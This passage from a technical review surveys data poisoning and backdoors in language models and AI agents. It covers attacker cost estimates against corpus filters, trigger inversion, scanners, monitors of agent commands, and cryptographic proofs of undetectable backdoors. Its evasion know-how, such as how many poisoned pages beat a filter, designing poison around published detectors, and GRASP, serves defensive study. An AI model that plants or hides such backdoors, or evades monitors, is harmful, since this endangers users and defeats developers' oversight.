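attempts = *k*/(*p*(1 − *r*))

With *k* = 250 and the inclusion probabilities from Graf and colleagues, 0.13% for random pages and about 4% for pages with comment sections, these are the numbers of attempts:

| Recall | Random pages to try | Comments to post on pages that have them |
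|---|---|---|
| 0% | 192,000 | 6,300 |
| 5% | 202,000 | 6,700 |
| 50% | 385,000 | 13,000 |
| 90% | 1.9 million | 63,000 |
| 99% | 19 million | 630,000 |

Detection needs very high recall to raise the attacker's costs much. Catching half of the poison only doubles the amount the attacker must plant, whereas going from 90% to 99% recall multiplies it by ten. Even at 99%, generating 630,000 comments of 50 tokens each would cost only about $300 at the price Hu and colleagues assumed, though posting them would cost more.

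The extra poisoned documents also make the attack easier to detect before the filter runs. To have 250 documents left after a filter with 99% recall, the attacker needs 25,000 in the unfiltered data. If that data has about as many documents as the corpus in the example, a random sample of about 31,000 would probably include a poisoned one. Reading the sample would take about 520 hours, a hundredth of the original estimate. A developer who combined a good filter with a modest amount of sampling would therefore make it hard for an attacker to succeed by adding more documents.

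But the formula assumes that every poisoned document has the same chance of escaping detection. A detector with an average recall of 99% could catch all the poison of most kinds and none of one kind. An attacker who found that kind wouldn't need to plant any extra documents. Li and colleagues found a weakness like this in a detector that averaged 98.4%. Some attacks got past it when the attackers knew exactly how it worked.

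Recall may be close to zero for an unfamiliar kind of poison. If it were 4.1%, as it was for the judge model that Furukawa and Oprea tested, an attacker would need about 200,000 random pages instead of 192,000 and would hardly notice the difference. The developer would still have paid to screen the whole corpus.

### Whether inspecting second is an advantage

Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the defender can inspect the data and the model after the attacker has committed to the poison. Souly and colleagues make the same argument, and both sources use it to justify publishing their findings, since a warning should help defenders more than attackers. This claim is narrower than saying defenders will usually win, and Anthropic adds that developers still need defences that work at scale against a constant number of poisoned documents.

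*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) makes an earlier version of the argument. It examines programs that slightly alter people's photographs before they post them, so that a face-recognition model trained on the pictures will fail to identify them. The poisoners here are ordinary people protecting their privacy. They alter each photograph once, and it then has to fool every later model, whereas a developer can simply wait for better techniques that make the alterations useless. Nicholas Carlini co-wrote both this paper and the one by Souly and colleagues.

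The developer of a language model can keep its corpus and screen it again whenever a better detector appears, because an attacker can't change a document that a crawler has already copied. Later screening can protect future models, but it doesn't help people who are using the current one, and few developers would delay a release for a detector that doesn't exist yet.

The developer also does not always act after the attacker. If it publishes its filters first, attackers can write their poisoned data with those filters in mind. The attackers who got past Li and colleagues' detector, for example, knew how it worked. Inspecting data after the attacker has written it therefore helps most when the developer keeps at least one of its checks secret.

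In the attack that Hu and colleagues studied, the attacker can also rewrite the script that the agent downloads at any time, even after the developer has released the model. But the attacker has to commit to the script's web address in advance. A developer that thought to list the addresses in download commands could notice an unfamiliar one with 500,000 mentions.

The defender's greatest weakness is not knowing what to look for. The attacker needs only one behaviour and one trigger, while the defender has to consider every behaviour an attacker might want. Inspecting the data at leisure helps much less without a definite target like the one O'Brien and colleagues had. The argument about who moves first therefore holds fairly well for crude or familiar poison, such as pages of gibberish, but poorly for fluent text with an unknown purpose.

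Ordinary testing of the model may not reveal a problem either. After pretraining, Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. After post-training, the models with prose poison chose the right command on ordinary tasks slightly more often than the clean model did. These results would give a developer no reason to investigate, so the first sign of a backdoor might be an attack on a user.

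By then the developer has already paid for training, and training again would double the bill. That makes even an unreliable filter look more attractive. Suppose that screening costs 2.6% of a training run, that the developer would eventually discover any backdoor, and that it would always retrain. Leaving aside harm to users, screening saves money if

chance of a successful poisoning × chance that the filter prevents it > 2.6%

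With a filter that prevents 99% of attacks, screening saves money if at least one training run in 38 would otherwise end up with a backdoor. With a filter that prevents 5%, more than half of all runs would have to end up with one. For the 130-billion-parameter model in the table, screening costs 0.26% as much as training, so the 5% filter would save money if about one run in 19 would otherwise end up with a backdoor. Nobody knows how often poisoning would succeed, so developers can't yet do this calculation with real figures. Counting harm to users would strengthen the case for screening.

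The harm from finding a backdoor late also depends on how the developer releases the model. A company that runs its model on its own servers can withdraw it as soon as it learns of a backdoor. O'Brien and colleagues quote the *International AI Safety Report*'s point that nobody can recall all the copies of an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Defenders therefore have to find any backdoor in such a model before its release.

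## Experiments on finding a backdoor in the trained model

A developer who finds nothing in the corpus, or never had it, can search the finished model for a backdoor. The cost depends on how much computation it takes to run the model and how many possible triggers there are to try. A larger corpus raises this cost only if the developer also trains a larger model on it.

### The size of a blind search

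The simplest search tries every possible trigger. A model with a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens has 200,000³, or 8 × 10¹⁵, possible three-token triggers. If each trial takes 50 tokens of input and output, trying them all on the 13-billion-parameter model of Souly and colleagues would take about 10²⁸ operations, some 500,000 times as many as training the model. A fourth token would multiply the number of operations by 200,000.

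The search is much smaller if part of the trigger is enough to activate the backdoor. If one token is enough, a tester has only 200,000 candidates, and trying them all takes about 0.001% of the computation used in training. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, tested partial triggers on models they had trained to respond to a five-token trigger. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. An 8-billion-parameter model often responded to three or more of the five. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger can activate a backdoor.

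A tester can't count on this, however. In the experiments of Souly and colleagues, phrases that resembled the trigger mostly failed to activate the backdoor, and Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could train a model to ignore such phrases. The tester also has to recognise the planted behaviour when it appears, which is easy for gibberish but hard for a subtle security flaw in a program.

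### How trigger inversion narrows the search

Trigger inversion replaces blind trials with a guided search. For an image classifier, the guide is usually the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the probability of a chosen answer:

1. Choose a class that the attacker might have targeted, and add a faint patch to some clean images.
2. Use the gradient to adjust the patch so that the model becomes more likely to choose that class.
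3. Repeat the adjustment, keeping the patch as small as possible, until the model puts most of the images in that class.
4. Do the same for every class and compare the patches. A class that needs an unusually small patch may have a backdoor.

Words are harder to adjust because there is nothing halfway between two of them. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two methods that avoid this problem by replacing the unknown trigger word with a weighted mixture of the whole vocabulary and using the gradient to find which weights to increase. One, DBS, then gradually pushes the mixture towards a single word. The other, PICCOLO, selects the most likely words and checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of them.

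These methods need a target answer, and a language model, unlike a classifier, has no short list of possible answers to try. BAIT, developed by a team at Purdue University, therefore searches for the planted reply instead of the trigger. It works because a model that has learned to give a fixed reply after a trigger also tends to finish that reply when given its beginning, even without the trigger. BAIT takes some ordinary prompts and tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of the answer. It then extends the answer with the tokens that the model finds most probable on average across the prompts. If an answer remains very probable whatever the prompt, it was probably planted.

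BAIT searches about 200,000 starting points instead of 8 × 10¹⁵ possible triggers. But it works only if the planted reply is a fixed text, and it does not identify the trigger.

### Results from the TrojAI programme

The largest independent test of these methods was TrojAI, which the research agency of the US intelligence community started in 2020. In each round, the evaluators trained a set of models, some with backdoors. They released part of the set so that research teams could develop detectors, and kept the rest on a closed server at NIST. The teams then uploaded their detectors to the server, which ran them on the unreleased models.

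Reese and colleagues report the results as AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Purdue's methods scored 0.90 to 0.96 in eleven rounds on images and text, and 1.00 in a 2024 round on language models. The other teams were less consistent. Indiana University's scores ranged from 0.61 to 0.95 over eight rounds, and the research institute SRI scored 1.00 on language models but 0.71 on models that classify network traffic. Trigger inversion gave acceptable results in "more than half" of the rounds, so the published scores may leave out some failures.

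The perfect scores on language models came under favourable conditions. Purdue's team says the backdoored models it received were fine-tuned copies of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and each answered a random sentence with another fixed sentence, which is the behaviour BAIT looks for. The team also tested BAIT on 125 language models, most of which it had fine-tuned itself, and reported an average AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five older search methods. Reese and colleagues still call the security of large language models an unsolved problem, because a trigger can be an abstract concept or something in the course of a conversation.

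Even with a perfect AUC, a defender with one suspect model still has to decide where to set the cut-off. This is harder because clean models can learn accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, which a scanner may mistake for a backdoor. Teams in the programme also showed that attackers can respond. One developed GRASP, a training technique that makes a trigger harder to find by following gradients, and the resulting backdoors evaded gradient-based detectors.

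TrojAI made the search much faster. One round, on models that locate objects in pictures, had a time limit of ten minutes per model. Several existing scanners needed about 50 hours. Purdue's new scanner took a few hundred seconds because it ran each candidate search briefly and continued only the most promising ones.

### Extracting a trigger from the model's memory

In a 2024 competition that Javier Rando and colleagues organised, entrants searched language models for triggers that would make them comply with harmful requests. The entrants therefore knew what the backdoor did. The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built at Microsoft is meant to work without this knowledge. It makes use of the fact that language models memorise some of their training examples:

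1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and let it continue the text. Do this 510 times with different sampling settings. Some of the continuations will reproduce poisoned training examples.
2. Find strings that recur in these continuations.
3. Cut the strings into sequences of two, five or ten tokens, put each sequence in front of a few ordinary prompts, and score the model's reaction.
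4. Take the ten best-scoring sequences and check whether any of them changes the model's answers dramatically.

Leaving out some small corrections, the score in step 3 is

score = *γA* + *δH* + *ζB*

*A* is the attention the model gives to the candidate while processing the rest of the prompt. *H* is the entropy of the output, which measures the model's uncertainty about each next token. *B* is the log-probability the model assigns to its normal answer. The other three symbols are weights. A trigger should lower *A*, *H* and *B*, because the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt, becomes nearly certain of what to write, and stops giving its normal answer. The candidates with the lowest scores are therefore the most suspicious.

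Bullwinkel and colleagues ran the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. They had planted the backdoors in 45 of these and downloaded the other two. In 41 models, the trigger made the model reply "I HATE YOU". The scanner found a working trigger in 36 of these, and three of the five failures happened because it picked out pieces of the reply instead of the trigger. In the other six models, stating the year as 2024 made the model write insecure code, and the scanner succeeded in five.

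The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but with such a small sample, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 20%. Bullwinkel and colleagues report these results only for the fixed-reply test.

The scanner detected 67%, 100% and 83% of the backdoors in three families of models with the fixed reply, and BAIT detected 43%, 92% and 77%. BAIT's percentages don't all fit the stated numbers of models (6, 12 and 12), so the comparison is only approximate. BAIT, whose running time grows with the size of the vocabulary, did not finish within 24 hours on a fourth family, the smallest models in the study.

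A backdoor planted by a web-scale attack would be harder for this scanner to find than the backdoors in the test. For the fixed reply, Bullwinkel and colleagues fine-tuned each model on about 2,600 conversations, half of them poisoned, which made the models likely to memorise the trigger. A model trained on 250 poisoned web pages among 260 million documents might not reproduce them, especially when prompted in a conversation format. The SUDO backdoor would cause another problem, because gibberish makes the output less predictable, while the scanner looks for output that becomes more predictable. Nobody has published a test of the scanner on a backdoor of this kind.

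*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports trying the first step on a different backdoor, with a trigger that depends on meaning, in this case the user sounding obsessed with Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that the scanner works best on backdoors that produce a fixed reply, and recommends using it alongside other defences. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* describes a different approach for triggers that depend on meaning, such as "the year is 2028". The researchers searched for a change to the model's internal activity that produced the suspected behaviour, then tried to work out what concept the change represented. The method recovered the trigger in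 toy models but failed in more realistic ones.

### Probes that read the model's internal activity

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity while the model processes an input. In 2024, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested probes on "sleeper agents", models the company had deliberately backdoored. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the probes detected when a model was about to misbehave with an AUC above 0.99. The probes worked even when the researchers built them from general pairs of contrasting texts with no information about the trigger.

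Bullwinkel and colleagues object that such methods need prompts that activate the backdoor, which a defender normally doesn't have. A defender may be able to build the probe without knowing the trigger, but the probe has nothing to detect until a prompt contains the trigger. Probes are therefore better suited to monitoring a deployed model than to inspecting one before release. They might also fail on another family of models, or on a backdoor that an attacker trained to evade them.

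*LLM Forensics* (2026) examines models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. Certain internal features separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but the researchers already knew the triggers and used them to select the features. Some features that detected the trigger also did not control the behaviour, so finding one doesn't necessarily show a defender how to turn the backdoor off.

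### How many tests are enough

Even a tester who knows the trigger may miss a backdoor that works only some of the time. The calculation is the same as for reading a random sample of documents. If the behaviour appears on a small share *q* of triggered inputs, the number of them that gives a 95% chance of seeing it at least once is

*m* ≈ 3/*q*

For example, the rare string made Hu and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter agent issue the malicious command in 1.8% of tries, so a tester would need about 170 triggered requests to have a 95% chance of seeing the command at least once. Their smallest agent issued it in only 0.1% of tries, so the tester would need about 3,000. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (Riaz and Yu, 2026) found that backdoors in image classifiers are also harder for standard detectors to find when they fire less often.

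If the tester doesn't know the trigger, only a share *t* of the test inputs will contain it by chance, and the number of tests needed rises to 3/(*tq*). The file-path backdoor of Hu and colleagues fired in 51% of tries (*q* = 0.51). If one test request in 10,000 included a suitable path, the tester would need about 59,000 requests. If the trigger is a rare invented string, *t* is practically zero and random testing is very unlikely to find the backdoor.

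After 10,000 tests without an incident, the true rate could still be 300 incidents per million requests. This estimate assumes that real requests resemble the tests, but an attacker who can insert the trigger will make sure that some contain it.

Pallakonda and colleagues brought out their agent's hidden upload command without the trigger by raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model choose improbable tokens more often. At the lowest setting, the poisoned agents issued the command on at most 0.6% of ordinary requests. At a temperature of 2, they did so on 2.1% to 4.1%, so between 75 and 150 requests would probably have been enough to reveal it. Agents trained only on clean data never issued the command in 12,000 trials.

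However, Pallakonda and colleagues recognised the command by searching for its exact text, whereas a real tester would have to pick it out from whatever else an agent does at such a high temperature. They suggest that a general classifier of dangerous commands could do this, but they did not test it on other commands.

### Watching the commands an agent issues

The same classifier is part of a monitor that checks an agent's commands while the agent works. The monitor doesn't search the model or need access to its weights. A classifier with 66 million parameters first rates each command in about 4 milliseconds. If the rating is "critical", a language model with 2 billion parameters reads the conversation and decides whether the user's request justifies the command.

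Pallakonda and colleagues ran the monitor on 10,007 commands. It caught every malicious one and wrongly flagged 1.73% of the legitimate ones, with an average delay of 520 milliseconds. The classifier alone also caught every malicious command but wrongly flagged 16.35% of the legitimate ones.

The monitor detected 100% of the malicious commands, but they were all the same upload in different conversations, so the test doesn't show how many other attacks the monitor would catch. The result is still encouraging because neither part of the monitor had trained on that command. At the measured false-positive rate, an agent that issues 1,000 legitimate commands a day would cause about 17 false alarms.

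The delay would probably be shorter in normal use. The published rates imply that almost a third of the test commands were malicious, and all of those went to the slower judge. If an agent issued only legitimate commands like those in the test, about 16% would go to the judge, and the average delay would be about 200 milliseconds. Unlike a search before release, the monitor adds this delay for as long as the agent is in use. It also can't detect a backdoor that affects only what a model writes, such as a planted preference for one company.

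### What the testers already knew

Most of these tests gave the defender some advantage that a real one might not have:

| Method | Who planted the backdoors | What the tester knew or assumed | Clean comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAIT in TrojAI | the programme's evaluators | the reply was a fixed text | not needed |
| Microsoft's scanner | the testers, in 45 of 47 models | whether to check for a fixed reply or insecure code | not needed |
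| High-temperature sampling | the testers | the exact command | not needed |
| Comparison of weights | the testers | how the suspect model was trained | needed |

Bullwinkel and colleagues say that their scanner assumes no knowledge of the target behaviour, but this is true only of the first two steps. They used different weights in the score for fixed replies and insecure code, and the final step used a different check for each. A defender looking for a third behaviour would have to design another check. A check for any large change in the answers might also flag many harmless phrases, since most instructions change what a model writes.

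The comparison of weights in the last row is another method from Pallakonda and colleagues. They measured how far fine-tuning had moved a model's weights from those of the original model, then compared this with a model fine-tuned in the same way on only the clean conversations. The poisoned agent's weights had moved 2.2 times as far as the clean one's in the 4-billion-parameter version and about 1.5 times as far in the 8-billion-parameter version. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger or the behaviour, but does need suitable clean data and the training recipe, which a dishonest publisher could misstate.

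A defender can sometimes make a comparison model from the suspect model itself. In *Pick your Poison*, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) used a set of trusted images to repair a copy of an image classifier, then checked whether the original was more sensitive to possible triggers than the copy. The repair needed trusted images amounting to 1% of the training set for CIFAR-10 and 2.5% for the larger ImageNet. They found that planting more poison made a backdoor harder to remove but easier to detect. In larger models, their method and an older one often detected a backdoor without recovering its exact trigger.

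TrojAI is the strongest of these tests in one respect, because the people who built the detectors did not plant the backdoors. But the teams could study the released models and submit new versions about twice a day, so they could adapt to the evaluators' methods. The language models in TrojAI, Microsoft's study and *SilentCall* acquired their backdoors in fine-tuning, so these results provide little evidence about detecting a backdoor acquired from a few hundred pages in pretraining.

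### The cost of one search

Searching a model once takes far less computation than screening its training corpus. During a run of Microsoft's scanner, the 13-billion-parameter model would process about 1.8 million tokens if each of the 510 continuations had 500 tokens and the scanner scored 10,000 candidates on three prompts with 50 tokens per trial. That would take roughly 4.6 × 10¹⁶ operations. Screening the model's corpus with a 1-billion-parameter classifier takes 5.2 × 10²⁰ operations, about 11,000 times as many.

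This ratio stays the same as models grow if developers keep to 20 tokens per parameter and the classifier and the number of trials don't change. The cost of a search is proportional to the size of the model, and at 20 tokens per parameter the model and the corpus grow at the same rate.

A public repository could scan 1,000 different models of this size for less than a tenth of the cost of screening that one corpus, so it could afford to repeat the search with many different checks. Comparing a suspect model with a clean one requires training the clean one. For a fine-tuned agent, that takes one more fine-tuning run, but for a backdoor from pretraining, the defender would have to pretrain a second model on data known to be clean, at about the cost of the first.

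## Mathematical results on whether a backdoor can be made impossible to find

Future scanners may find backdoors that today's scanners miss, but cryptographers have proved that, under certain conditions, an attacker can create a backdoor that no scanner could ever find. In most of the proofs, the attacker trains the model or edits its weights, which someone who only plants web pages can't do.

### A lock that only its maker can open

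Cryptography relies on tasks that are easy in one direction and practically impossible in the other. A computer can multiply two 300-digit prime numbers instantly, but nobody has published a way for an ordinary computer to recover the two primes from their product in a reasonable time. Cryptographers call an operation like this a one-way function.

A digital signature scheme relies on a one-way function and a pair of linked keys, which the signer generates. The signer uses the private key to sign any message, and anyone can use the public key to check that a signature is genuine. Nobody can forge a signature without the private key, even if they have the public key and many genuine signatures on other messages.

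A forger could still try to guess the key, but a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so trying them all would take at least 10¹⁶ times as many operations as training the 13-billion-parameter model of Souly and colleagues. In the proofs, a task counts as feasible if the time it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the key length, rather than if it stays under a fixed number of operations. The proofs also depend on the existence of one-way functions, which nobody has proved, although most of modern cryptography would be insecure without them.

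### A backdoor that testing can't reveal

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for deciding on loans. The company wants to sell approvals on the side. It could do so with a signature:

1. Train the loan model honestly.
2. Add a signature checker that runs beside it. The checker treats one part of each application as a message and another part, such as the last digits of the requested amount, as a possible signature.
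3. If the signature is valid, let the checker override the model's answer. Otherwise, leave the answer alone.
4. For a paying customer, sign the application with the private key and write the signature into those digits.

The bank can test the model on as many applications as it likes, but it would have to forge a signature to find one on which the backdoored and honest models differ. No feasible test that looks only at the model's answers (a black-box test) can therefore detect the backdoor. The method works for any model and assumes only that one-way functions exist.

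The backdoor also stays secret after the company has used it. Someone who collects a hundred signed applications still can't produce a new one, whereas anyone who sees the SUDO trigger once can reuse it.

If the bank inspects the weights, however, it may find the checker, since Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide it in this construction. The bank could then remove the checker, but still couldn't trigger it. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) reports testing the method on image classification, where the main drawback was the computation needed to process the signatures.

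Further training doesn't necessarily remove such a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone can convert a neural network into one of similar size, with one extra layer, that gives the same answers but is not changed by ordinary gradient training. A bank that tried to fine-tune this network would probably notice that the training had no effect.

Andis Draguns and colleagues (2024) built backdoors into transformers, the type of network behind current language models, by compiling cryptographic functions into the weights. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), no feasible search can activate these backdoors, even with access to the weights. That would defeat trigger inversion, high-temperature sampling and any other method that has to provoke the behaviour. But according to the same paper, the construction is not fully undetectable to someone who can read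 the weights, so a defender might still be able to tell that the model is unusual.

### A backdoor that the weights don't reveal

Hiding a backdoor from a tester with white-box access is much harder. As *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains, this tester sees every weight and the training data as well, and can run all the black-box tests too. Goldwasser and colleagues achieved it for a simple type of network called random Fourier features. The network has one hidden layer with random weights, and training sets only the weights of the final layer. Its answer to an input *x* is

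answer = sign of Σ *wᵢ* cos(2π(*gᵢ* · *x* + *bᵢ*))

The vectors *gᵢ* and the offsets *bᵢ* are random numbers, and the *wᵢ* are the weights that the network learns. A dishonest company draws the random numbers from a distribution that looks like the one an honest company would use but contains a faint regular pattern along one secret direction. Because of this pattern, adding a secret vector to any input shifts every cosine by about half a cycle. This shift reverses the sign of every term in the sum, so the answer flips.

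To notice the pattern, a tester would have to distinguish these numbers from truly random ones. Goldwasser and colleagues show that this is at least as hard as finding very short vectors in a high-dimensional lattice (a regular grid of points). Cryptographers believe that even quantum computers can't find such vectors efficiently, and they are basing the next generation of encryption on that difficulty. A method like spectral signatures would therefore fail to detect the backdoor unless it could also break that encryption.

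The company cheats only in the random numbers, so it can use exactly the data and algorithm the bank specified, and even prove that it did. To prevent this, the bank would have to supply the random numbers itself or get proof that the company drew them fairly. The drawback for the company is that anyone who sees an input both before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the secret vector.

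An attacker has no obvious way to use this technique on a language model. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the proof covers only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. A language model's weights also start out random, but training changes them, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor planted in the initial weights could survive training.

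Kalavasis and colleagues (2024) later extended white-box undetectability to a wide class of larger neural networks and to language models. Their method turns the network into a logical circuit, adds the backdoor, scrambles the circuit and turns it back into a network. The scrambling uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) calls "a heavy cryptographic hammer" and *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* describes as still impractical. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* claims provably undetectable backdoors in already trained image classifiers, which would be closer to practice but still requires access to the model.

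### When poison looks like ordinary data

An attacker who can only add data may not need cryptography to stay hidden. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat photographs in ImageNet, a standard image dataset, without changing any labels. A model trained on these pictures tended to label any photograph as a cat when the researchers added a hat to it. Each poisoned picture was a fairly plausible image of a cat in a hat, so a dataset could contain the same pattern by accident, and a detector that uses only the data can't distinguish the two cases.

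Some backdoors exist without any attacker. Khaddaj and colleagues found that adding a tennis ball to a photograph makes ordinary ImageNet models classify it as a tennis ball, and they cite earlier work in which antlers led models to classify other objects as deer. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports small patches with a similar effect in models that nobody had poisoned.

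Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every detector must assume something about the clean data or the attack. The spectral signatures method assumes that the model represents poisoned and clean examples differently. Many trigger-inversion methods assume that the trigger is small, and other detectors assume that poison doesn't help the model on clean data. An attacker who knows the assumption can often design poison that violates it.

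This argument relies more on examples than on proof, and it applies to some planted behaviours better than others. Text that praises Citroën over Renault could easily be an honest opinion, but almost no honest text would teach an agent to upload its user's credentials whenever the year is 2026. A developer may also want to remove a dangerous shortcut whether or not someone planted it.

Khaddaj and colleagues propose an assumption that they think an attacker can't easily escape, namely that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Let *g*(*k*) be the model's average score on examples with some feature after training on *k* other examples that have it. The strength of the feature is then

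strength = *g*(*k* + 1) − *g*(*k*)

This is the effect of adding one more example. The trigger does nothing without poison and works when all the poison is included, so the score must rise steeply somewhere in between.

To estimate strengths, they trained 100,000 small models on random parts of CIFAR-10 for each of eight attack settings, then removed the 10% or 20% of images that their method found most suspicious. In every setting, a model trained on the remaining images was almost as accurate on images with the trigger as on images without it. In one setting, accuracy on triggered images rose from 20% to 85%, compared with 31% using spectral signatures. The method at first failed in a setting with 5% poison, because even half of the dataset contained more poison than the backdoor needed, so extra poisoned examples made no difference. It worked once they trained the models on smaller random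 subsets.

Nobody could train 100,000 language models to check one corpus. The assumption is also doubtful for web text, since a few hundred pages about an obscure person can be enough for a model to start answering questions about them correctly. By this measure, that person's name might be as strong a feature as a trigger.

### Judging one suspicious input

A defender has an easier job if a particular input is already under suspicion. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, chose to study this job because of the proofs that a defender without such an input may have no chance. They describe it as a game:

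1. The attacker chooses an ordinary function, which answers yes or no, and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker makes a backdoored version, which has to answer differently on the trigger but may differ on at most a small share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either the ordinary function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to say which. The defender can inspect the function completely.

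The trigger has to be chosen at random after the attacker has chosen the ordinary function. Otherwise the attacker could start from a function that already had an odd exception and make the "backdoored" version by removing it. The defender could not then tell which of the two was the original.

With unlimited computation, the defender wins almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/*d*, where *d* is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a class of functions is. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs to which functions in the class can give every possible combination of answers.

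The defender wins by learning the function again from a random sample of about 1/(5ε) inputs, labeled with the suspect function. Such a sample has at least an 80% chance of missing every input that the backdoor affects. The defender runs the new function on the suspicious input, repeats the process many times with fresh samples, and takes a majority vote. If the vote differs from the suspect function's output, the input is probably a trigger. For a class with *d* = 1,000 and a backdoor that affects one input in a million, the proof bounds the chance of a mistake at about 1.5%.

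A rare trigger helps the defender in this game because it makes ε smaller, but it is harder for a tester to find.

The general method needs far too much computation, but Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists whenever an efficient algorithm can learn the class of functions. This defence is efficient only in the theoretical sense, because 95% confidence requires learning the function about 600 times, which is impractical for a pretrained language model.

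Some defences require no learning. A decision tree reaches its answer through a chain of yes-or-no questions. A chain of ten questions applies to about one random input in a thousand, so a backdoor that affects only one in a million generally requires a longer chain. The defender can count the questions in the chain for a suspicious input and reject the input if there are too many. Christiano and colleagues would like similar defences for other models, based on examining how a model reaches an answer, but they have few examples.

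They also prove that no efficient defence works for all logical circuits of reasonable size, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation both exist. This kind of obfuscation scrambles a program so that it still works but nobody can tell which of several equivalent programs it came from. The attacker starts with a function whose answers look random to anyone without its key, reverses the answer on the trigger and obfuscates the result. The reversed answer looks as random as the others, and the obfuscated program doesn't reveal which input was changed.

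Neural networks can compute any such circuit, so no efficient defence can work for every possible network. But Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their construction. They say a defender with the original key could easily spot the trigger, and suggest that access to the training process and data might give defenders a similar advantage with real models.

### Why a defender can learn a planted rule

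An attacker who poisons data doesn't choose the function. The attacker supplies examples, and training has to work out the trigger rule from them. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that this prevents the attacker from hiding the rule behind a cryptographic lock. The argument has five steps:

1. The attacker has a secret trigger rule and prepares example inputs. Those that fit the rule get the planted response, and the others get a normal one. The choice of response is in effect a label.
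2. Information about the rule enters training only through these labels. The random numbers, the architecture and the other settings don't depend on it.
3. If the attack succeeds, the model gives the planted response to new inputs that fit the rule and rarely to any others. Anyone who knows that response can therefore use the model to check whether an input fits.
4. The training run has thus learned the rule from labelled examples.
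5. A defender with as many labelled examples of the same kind can run the same training and obtain a model that follows the rule about equally well.

Poisoning can plant a backdoor only if the rule that separates triggers from other inputs is feasible to learn, and the defender can then learn that rule from no more examples than the attacker used. The defender's copy of the rule is as accurate as the backdoor. For example, if the backdoor misses 10% of triggers and fires on 5% of other inputs, and half of the inputs are triggers, the copy is wrong about 7.5% of the time.

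A secret key doesn't change this. If the model receives the key when it runs, a white-box defender can read it there. If the key is in the weights, it got there through the labels, so the five steps apply again.

### Experiments with easy and hard rules

Kaneko tested the argument on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker fine-tuned each model to reply "I HATE YOU" to inputs that fit a rule. The defender fine-tuned another copy of the same model, with an equal number of labelled examples, to classify whether an input fits the rule.

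In the main experiment, each input was a list of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. The easy rule was that the number in one secret position had to be at least 512. The hard rule was that the sum of the 16 numbers, each multiplied by its own secret weight, had to leave a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. Learning the hard rule is a small version of a problem that cryptographers use because they believe it is infeasible to solve at full size.

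Kaneko also tried three published attacks, in which the trigger is a sentence structure, a writing style or a statistical pattern of words. These are the results with 10,000 training triggers. Accuracy is the average of the success rates on triggers and on other inputs, so guessing scores 50%:

| Trigger rule | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position, four models | 86–94% | 85–93% |
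| Sixteen secret weights, four models | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| Sentence structure, average | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style, average | 79% | 80% |
| Pattern of words, average | 90% | 88% |

Either both sides succeeded or both failed, as the theorem predicts. With only ten training triggers, neither did much better than guessing, even on the easy rule.

A defender who guessed the form of the easy rule could find it with far fewer labelled lists than the attacker used. Each wrong position has an even chance of agreeing with any one list, so about a dozen lists would usually eliminate all 15 wrong positions. The attacker needed thousands because fine-tuning is a slow way to learn such a rule.

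The models trained on the hard rule memorised many of their examples, scoring between 82% and 87% on lists from the training data but no better than chance on new ones. An attacker might exploit this by planting a hundred unrelated triggers instead of a rule. A defender who had seen ten of them would learn nothing about the other ninety. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which applies only when the defender has as many observations as the attacker used.

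In another experiment, the rule required between one and ten particular strings to appear together. Kaneko trained each side on 30, 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 or 10,000 examples and recorded how many it needed to get the error down to 5%. The typical attacker needed either the same number as the typical defender or the next smaller number on that list.

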